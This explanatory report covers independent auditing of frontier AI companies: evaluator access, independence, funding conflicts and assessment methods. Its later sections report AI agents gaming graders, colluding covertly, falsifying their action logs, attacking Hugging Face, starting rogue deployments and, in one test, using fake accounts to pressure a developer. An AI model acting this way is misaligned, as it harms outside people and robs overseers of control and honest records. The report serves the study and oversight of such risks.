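Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices that it provides. They also want to stop companies from watching the auditors' tests, but a company can usually see what people do on the machines it gives them. Software that protects both sides' secrets may eventually help. OpenMined has tried its version with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

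### METR's team inside Anthropic

Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that in September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators desks, access badges and a view of Anthropic's training and safety procedures. The evaluators would be able to publish their main findings about risks, incidents and practices, including what access they "received or didn't receive". That last right is important because outsiders otherwise can't know what access Anthropic withheld. Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

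Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees have equipment and workspace from the company and can use its internal tools with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can watch models develop in training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. Six people cannot watch everything at a frontier developer, so much of the arrangement's value will depend on who decides what they examine.

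Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. METR may say that Anthropic has used this power and whether the missing information was important to its findings. METR's rights to look and to publish do not let it stop a release.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will assess models' alignment, test their safeguards and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, and set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

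### What the other companies have done

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported Amodei's plan within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft soon followed. They gave up nothing by doing so, and Ough points out that AI companies have not always followed through on their safety initiatives. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

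| Company | Did its chief support embedding in September? | Access and steps taken | Promise for the end of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, Amodei proposed it | METR's pilot, then a METR team with employee-like access | Hire outside safety auditors |
| OpenAI | Yes | METR's pilot; published parts of its agreements for testing before release | Hire outside safety auditors |
| Google | Yes, through Hassabis | METR's pilot | Hire outside safety auditors |
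| Meta | Not among the supporters that evaluators listed | METR's pilot | Hire outside safety auditors |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Yes | Not in METR's pilot | Hire outside safety auditors |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not in METR's pilot | Not among the six companies the White House named |

Companies' endorsements did not always match their actions. Meta was not on the list of supporters, but it had already given METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. Musk and Nadella supported embedding, but neither xAI nor Microsoft had taken part in that pilot.

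*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators. But neither that expansion nor the December promise necessarily means embedding anyone. By Anthropic's account, the White House accord that preceded the promise committed companies to working with "auditors or evaluators", and a company could meet that commitment with a few weeks of AAL-1 testing. The useful questions about any auditor hired in December will be what it can see and for how long.

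### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Six days after Amodei's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Evaluators benefit from a demand that companies let them in, but several of the conditions would also restrict the evaluators.

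The signatories want evaluators to be independent of the company and to have full control over what they write. The company should not own them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to their findings. METR's right to publish without a veto meets some of these conditions. Accenture may find them harder to meet, since it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

They also want each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Anthropic is moving in this direction, although METR is the only organisation it has named as already having employee-like access.

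On transparency, the signatories accept that companies can remove information to protect trade secrets, customers, privacy, security and public safety. But they want a time limit on the process, narrow confidentiality agreements, and direct access to the company's board. Anthropic's categories may well match theirs, but its right to interpret those categories leaves it considerable control.

Protection from retaliation is probably the weakest part of Anthropic's arrangement. The signatories want companies not to sue evaluators over unwelcome findings, and they want funding that would continue after such findings. As Gyges argued, Anthropic could dismiss METR. A promise not to do so would help, but METR would still depend on the company to keep that promise.

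Anthropic comes closest to providing the access the signatories ask for. They want evaluators to have the same systems, data and physical spaces that senior employees use for comparable risk assessments, and Anthropic has offered METR roughly that. They also ask for candid, one-to-one conversations with staff. Anthropic's promise that evaluators can speak directly to employees is a good start, but it leaves open whether a manager can sit in or forbid certain subjects.

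The forum's AEF-1 standard turns some of these ideas into contract terms. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, and they cite it in arguing that payment should not depend on the results and that evaluators should choose their own methods and measures of success.

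Standard terms would be an improvement. Companies now negotiate most of these contracts separately and in secret, and sometimes nobody outside learns who the evaluator was. If every evaluator insisted on the same terms, a company could not seek out the one with the least demanding terms. The signatories say that AEF-1 has already been adopted in METR's pilot, SecureBio's principles and a Transluce evaluation concerning mental health. But AEF-1 cannot force a company to sign, and the signatories say far more work is necessary.

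### When a conclusion expires

An audit can be accurate but already out of date when it is published. METR's pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, but the results came out on 19 May. When METR agreed in November that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, it meant the models that existed on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. Readers could easily have thought it meant the models Anthropic was using in November.

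An audit's findings may also not apply to newer models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and explicitly excludes Claude Mythos Preview. Evidence that a weaker model is safe gives little assurance about a stronger one, which may be able to do what the weaker one could not.

Even if the model stays the same, its risks can change. The company might connect it to the internet, loosen a filter, send some users' requests to a different model or let more employees use it without supervision. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to list the conditions on which its conclusion depends, such as the model version, its safety settings and how people access it. If one of those conditions changed, the conclusion would lapse or be downgraded until the auditor had reviewed the change.

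Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's management, safety culture and general security once or twice a year, because these change slowly. A large training run, further training of an existing model, a release or a serious incident should trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would track changes in settings and behaviour that happen too often for people to follow. The company should tell the auditor about important changes in advance, because an auditor who first learns of a new model from its public announcement has missed the period when the company was already using it internally.

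The hard part is deciding which changes are important. Financial auditors have established ways of judging whether an error is large enough to matter, but nobody has agreed on how much more capable a model must become before an earlier audit's conclusions no longer apply. Auditors will spend their time on trivial updates if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, or the company gets to set it, the company could make a long series of small changes and keep using an audit of a system that has since changed substantially.

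Audit findings about past events stay valid longer. If an auditor establishes that staff did not use a model before its safety tests ended, that will still be true a year later, but it will not show that the company waited for the tests to end before using its next model.

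## Choosing and paying evaluators so that they stay independent

An auditor can get all the access it asks for and still write a lenient report. If the company chose the auditor, pays it and can replace it next year, the auditor loses business by being strict. This happens without bribery, because companies ask around before choosing an auditor and contact difficult ones less often. After a few years, most of the firms still in the market are ones that clients find easy to work with.

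An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company may still need its permission to see the next unreleased model. The evaluator's staff may hope for a job at the company, which can pay far more than a nonprofit. Some of them may be friends with the people whose work they are judging, or live with them. Money, access, careers and social ties need separate remedies, because removing one dependence can leave another that badly compromises the evaluator.

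### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

From 1996, plants in Gujarat, India, with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, and a proper audit of a typical plant would have cost the auditor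 about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

Duflo and colleagues randomly chose half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the work and left a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

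The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the researchers rechecked a sample of these plants too, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system, compared with about 5% under the new rules.

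Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest under the new ones, so it is unlikely that the new rules simply attracted better auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator usually acted. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it usually did so, or cut off the electricity, when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

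The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflated the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. They estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that it brought benefits of about $7,300.

### What carries over to AI

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in 1997 that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same firms became more truthful when their terms changed. But the results also cast doubt on rules that leave the client in charge, because auditors in Gujarat lied before the experiment despite certification and a three-year limit.

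Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. A chimney reading has a right answer, and engineers agree on how to get it, but two honest teams could study the same AI model and disagree about whether it would undermine its developer's control. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, both would have a reason to repeat the conventional view. Paying for accuracy would make more sense for narrower facts, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported and what the scores were. The company would have to keep an exact copy of the model and its settings so that someone could repeat the tests.

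Another option is to test evaluators by planting a problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires an inspector changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, this could mean giving evaluators a model deliberately trained to misbehave in certain situations. An evaluator that missed the problem might be incompetent rather than lenient, but readers of its reports would want to know either way.

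Frontier AI also has far fewer auditors to assign. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the study, so random assignment was easy. Only a handful of organisations can currently assess a frontier developer, and they need far longer to understand one than an engineer needs to understand a factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors have to learn a lot about each client, assignments should probably last longer than a year.

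One possible advantage of a small market is that a well-known evaluator has more to lose from a scandal. But Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough. They point out that, without regulatory oversight, even very concentrated American markets failed to keep the quality of reporting reliably high.

### What changed in finance

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts, and in 2000 had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors of public companies. This body decides who may carry out audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. The act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited.

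Congress did not change who hires the auditor, so companies still choose and pay their own. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but the act did not require it.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the borrower usually pays for its own rating. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence from Griffin and Tang (2011) that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that charged borrowers with one that charged investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

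In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings up front. This was a useful but modest change that made it harder for a borrower to pay only if it liked the result. As of their 2013 study, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

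Anthropic is paying Accenture directly to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company's announcement of this arrangement also said the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which existed yet.

The two companies also do a lot of other business together. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that they were forming a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc reports that by September 2026 Accenture had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

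Anthropic says independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could surely survive losing the evaluation fees, but it sells services built on Claude and its staff use Claude in their work. By any ordinary reading, that looks like operational dependence. A damning report on Claude would also make those services harder to sell. If Accenture were auditing Anthropic's finances instead, American independence rules would probably disqualify it.

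Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it still depends on the AI industry because clients have to trust AI products before they will pay Accenture to install them.

A reasonable defence of the contract is that a pooled fund could take a long time to set up, and Anthropic will release more models in the meantime. But this only explains why Anthropic is paying, and it could still have let someone else choose the evaluator. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can already approve outside reviewers of its risk reports, and could do the same here. The trust is not wholly separate from Anthropic, but using it would be better than having managers pick their own examiner. It would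 also help if the companies published the fees, and if the evaluators' pay and promotion did not depend on how much Claude business Accenture wins.

### The dispute over METR's independence

METR avoids most of these commercial conflicts. It relies mainly on donations, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

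Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove to be a meaningful check. Some of the supporting claims are stronger than others.

**Free model use.** METR confirms that it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the units of text by which companies charge for using a model. Gyges thinks the free tokens are worth millions of dollars, and METR gives no figure. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so free tokens for that purpose are a form of access rather than a gift. But METR also uses them for its own research and engineering, where it would otherwise have to pay for tokens. It could answer much of the criticism by publishing what the free tokens are worth, or by paying for all its model use except the tests of each company's own models.

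Gyges traces links between METR's funding and Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Gyges also says that METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

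Karnofsky's job and marriage are public knowledge, but the RAND grant is harder to confirm. METR's published list of funders includes neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, though METR says the list is incomplete. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof. Even if the grant happened as described, a donor two steps away has much less influence than a paying client. Still, METR's rule against donations from AI companies' employees should also cover the companies' investors, whom METR's summary of the rule does not mention.

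METR has acknowledged that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. It also reported that one of the lead investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which METR examined, is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

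Gyges's case is strongest on personal ties. Under accounting rules, an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges applies the same standard to the auditor's managers, because a boss with friends at the company can affect the auditor's career.

Gyges says METR has about 35 employees. That looks roughly right, since METR's website names 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. Gyges guesses that only a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluations. That is hard to reconcile with Boero's (2026) report, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, that six of its staff moved into Anthropic a month later.

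Auditors can take samples instead of watching everything, but METR still could not audit the whole industry. Placing six evaluators at each of the six companies that have promised to work with outside auditors would take 36 people, more than METR's entire technical staff.

Gyges is right that METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, which Anthropic can withdraw. The effect on METR's work is hard to measure. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR, Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say its feedback did not change any of their conclusions. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its draft before the company sees it, and outsiders would have no way of knowing if it did.

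There is some evidence that METR does not behave this way. In November it disclosed how heavily Anthropic had redacted its assessment and said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, both of which were inconvenient for the company.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it does not make the evaluator less biased toward its friends. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. METR should probably do this, because it would be a cheap way to find out how serious the conflicts are.

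AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is true, though convenient for the companies. It is a good reason to let evaluators hire former company staff, but not to let those staff assess their friends' work. Someone with close friends at Anthropic could evaluate Google instead.

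The proposed alternatives have their own problems. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations look only at performance and neglect, for example, how often models create software vulnerabilities. But a firm like this may want AI companies' business, as Accenture does. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals have the skill and incentive to find faults, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate them and to copy what they see.

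METR is more financially independent of Anthropic than Accenture is, but it probably has closer personal ties to the company. Gyges also accuses Dario Amodei of comparing METR to a bank regulator to sabotage real oversight, and METR of complicity for not correcting him. Friendships and funding links cannot prove either accusation. After its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR had said that it did not claim to have audited the models or to provide meaningful oversight.

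### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay into a common fund | Audit fees, plus staff to run the fund | A company can stop paying if it dislikes a report, unless the law forbids it |
| A regulator assigns the evaluator | A public body with enough expertise to choose well | The regulator may itself be weak, political or close to the industry |
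| Evaluators rotate | Each new team has to learn the company from scratch | There are too few qualified evaluators to rotate |
| Staff wait before moving between company and evaluator | Evaluators lose some of their best recruits | Friendships outlast the waiting period |
| Several evaluators work at once | Higher fees and more people who know the company's secrets | They may share the same donors, friends and blind spots |
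| Evaluators need accreditation | Exams, inspections and renewals | A competent evaluator may still be lenient |
| A separate body checks the evaluators' work | Skilled staff and access to the same confidential material | The checkers may grow too friendly with the evaluators |

Duflo and colleagues explain why adopting only one or two of these changes may achieve little. If a central fund pays the auditor but the company still chooses it, the company can shop around for a lenient one. Rechecks do little good if a reputation for leniency still wins an auditor its next client. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to cover the work, and higher fees without rechecks may only make lenient auditors richer. The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Auditors did report noticeably higher pollution once their pay depended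 on accuracy, but this finding comes from comparing reports over time, not randomly assigned groups.

AI companies should be able to afford a common fund. Anthropic's planned spending alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, which would pay for dozens of audits even at Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of high assurance. It is harder to stop companies from withdrawing when they dislike a report. Until a law requires them to contribute, they could pay for several years in advance and give up the right to a refund. A contract could also protect the evaluator's access for the same period, since even a fully funded evaluator could do little without it.

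Having a regulator assign evaluators would be the most direct way to stop companies from choosing their own, but this looks unlikely in the United States for now. Curi reported in September that the White House preferred the industry to find ways to police itself, and a White House official said the leading companies needed to agree on what they wanted. A less ambitious version would let an outside panel pick from a short list of qualified evaluators, excluding any with close ties to the company. Terms of perhaps three years would give evaluators time to learn how the company works, and if two evaluators served staggered terms, one of them would always know it well.

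Waiting periods cost less but do less to protect independence. Sarbanes-Oxley bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that audit at the firm within the previous year. For AI evaluation, moves from evaluator to company are probably more worrying than moves the other way, since an evaluator hoping for a much better-paid job may avoid offending potential employers. A year's wait would reduce the temptation. But a rule that applied too broadly would drive away people with recent experience of frontier models, and that experience goes out of date quickly.

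Using several evaluators, which the AI Evaluator Forum also wants, makes it harder for a company to punish one of them quietly. This works best if the evaluators are substantially different. METR and Accenture would be a useful pair because METR has close social ties to the industry and Accenture has close commercial ties, so each might notice what the other was reluctant to say.

Accreditation alone does not guarantee honest evaluations. Gujarat required its auditors to have relevant degrees and some experience, but accredited firms still reported false readings. Accrediting AI evaluators could screen out the incompetent and give someone the power to expel the dishonest, but only if a separate body checked their work. This body would have to recruit from the same small field as the evaluators and the companies. It could keep its staff small by repeating a random fifth of the tests, as Gujarat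 did, without telling the evaluators in advance which ones.

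## Carrying out the assessment

Once an evaluator has settled its access and terms, it can gather its own evidence, judge an argument the company has written, or reconstruct a past incident. METR did all three in 2026. That year, Britain's AI Security Institute also ran a hacking test that itself became an incident.

### Looking for rogue deployments at four companies

In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR examined whether the AI agents working inside those companies could start a rogue deployment. For example, an agent assigned to fix some code might start copies of itself on the company's chips and keep them running unnoticed.

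Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and the model's raw reasoning, along with confidential information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR also tested public models and drew on system cards and published research. It wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one on which confidential facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

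80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a red-teamer, someone who plays the attacker to find weaknesses, spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be an evil Claude and looking for a way to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. An exercise like this hints at what a more capable model might manage, which tests of current models cannot do. METR had this kind of evidence only from Anthropic, so it probably understood the other three companies' defences less well.

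Between February and April, METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI tools at work, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. A survey can show how much work people hand over to agents, but not misbehaviour that none of them noticed.

METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, all of which a rogue deployment requires. Means are the harmful things an agent can do, motive is whether it might try to do them, and opportunity is whether the attempt would get past the company's safeguards.

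METR counted much less than hostility to humans as a "motive". It found that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks, and The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. An agent that will cheat to finish a task might also take extra computing power without permission if that would get the task done. On means, METR found that agents were much less reliable than human experts and had much worse judgement.

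METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments". The agents could not have made these deployments highly robust, so a company that tried hard to find and shut one down would probably have succeeded. METR expected this to change substantially within months and planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

"Plausibly" is vague enough that one reader could take it to mean 5% and another 50%. The reassuring half of the conclusion also depends on the agents being clumsy, which is the part most likely to go out of date. Less than two months after METR published it, agents that OpenAI was testing secretly coordinated an attack on another company. The attack made METR's warning look well judged, although it was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had launched the agents itself.

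METR openly acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information, and METR would not tell anyone. The four named companies all stayed, but readers cannot know whether another joined and left. The option to withdraw also gave METR a reason to avoid upsetting companies during the pilot.

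Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some revealing details were removed without a note. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so readers can't tell which of them monitors its agents worst.

METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. Dropping claims that can't be defended is good practice, but METR connects these decisions with its need for good relations with the companies. An evaluator without that need might have looked for better evidence instead.

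METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. That is probably true, although there had been few others. The companies had no right to approve the public report and saw a draft only a week before publication, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required their approval.

### Accepting a conclusion and rejecting the argument for it

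In August 2026 Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026, on the blog ai.rud.is). In their October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues said their best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards.

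They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The structure of Anthropic's argument helps to explain how they could agree with the verdict but not with every claim behind it. Some of the eight claims are about what the models can do, some about whether the models are misaligned, and some about whether safeguards would limit the damage if they were. A reader convinced by the claims about what the models can do can accept the verdict without believing the others.

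The claims about misalignment are the hardest to establish. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that its models do not have severe, undiscovered misalignment across all their behaviour: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It says two of these reasons make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", but concludes that overall it is "very unlikely".

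Combining moderate evidence in this way is legitimate if the reasons are fairly independent, but reasons that share a weakness could all fail together. For instance, the evidence that earlier models behaved well comes partly from earlier tests. If models have been recognising tests for some time, the first and last reasons are both much weaker.

The reasoning behind an assessment matters even when everyone agrees on the verdict. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe can happen only if a model is misaligned, is capable of causing one, and gets past the safeguards.

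| | Company's estimate | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model is misaligned | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| If so, it is capable of causing a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| If so, the safeguards fail | 1 in 5 | Certain |
| Overall risk now | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Overall risk if the next model has a 1 in 10 chance of being capable enough | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |

The company and the reviewer might both call the present risk low. But the reviewer's estimate depends almost entirely on the model's limited abilities, so the next model would alarm the reviewer, while the company could still feel fairly comfortable. A company that quotes only the reviewer's verdict leaves out this dependence on limited abilities, which matters most for its future models.

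METR had made a similar criticism before. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

Jurkovic and colleagues started their October review before Anthropic offered evaluators fuller access, and they expected later reviews to have different terms. They could criticise the monitoring only because Anthropic had included unflattering examples in the private version. Anthropic deserves some credit for including them and for letting the criticism stand, but a company that disclosed less might have received a more favourable review.

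### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, data and code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for the nonprofit Redwood Research and joined them under contract.

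The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be hacked in the intended way, but the agents' instructions did not include this information. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and some ran for days.

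OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all used the same internal software store. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task worked out that it could leave messages there and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any of their tasks. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could then have submitted the flags and got perfect scores. But the agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and expected a grader to read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They spent the next few days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI did not have.

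One agent organised much of this work. During its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. About 700 agents, most of those active on the board, eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their instructions.

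#### What the investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and raw reasoning. They estimate that this covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis.

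The original plan was for a single two-day visit. After that visit, the investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied much fuller records. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that major findings emerged only then. For example, the investigators had thought until the third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a project stage, when it was the name of the agent organising the work.

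OpenAI chose the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. That left out a later episode, between 13 and 19 July, in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also excluded OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned fixes and earlier incidents during training. The seven questions the investigators had to answer covered the models, the tests and the agents' behaviour, but not decisions by OpenAI's staff.

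This is a serious omission, because OpenAI had already had a warning. On 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the software store, where they were also leaving each other messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and switched to a fresh copy of the store. It approved a restart on 7 July, and a day later the agents were communicating again. The investigation's scope did not include the obvious question of what the people who approved the restart knew.

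#### What they added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal test solutions, according to The Decoder. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds that people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible.

Wijk and colleagues found a much larger group with a different aim. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could game it. This affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents had been trying to get the answers, better protection for the answers might have prevented the attack, but they already had a way to get the flags. Removing the impossible tasks and keeping the agents apart would probably have helped more.

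The investigators also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Over 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications, which looked like trials of the technique and were easy to spot. The investigators found no case of an agent successfully editing or deleting its records afterwards, but could not rule it out. Those records were their main evidence, so this leaves some doubt about all their other findings.

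OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The report also says that the outside investigation informed OpenAI's own analysis, so it is hard to be sure who discovered what.

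Mowshowitz compared the two accounts in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He liked some of OpenAI's practical fixes but thought its report mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little self-reflection about decision-making or safety culture. The outside investigators' findings about the agents astonished him. His complaint about the lack of self-reflection seems fair, but the outside investigators could not fill that gap either.

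They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### A hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute

In a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, the institute asked the model to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended limits in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code,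 according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

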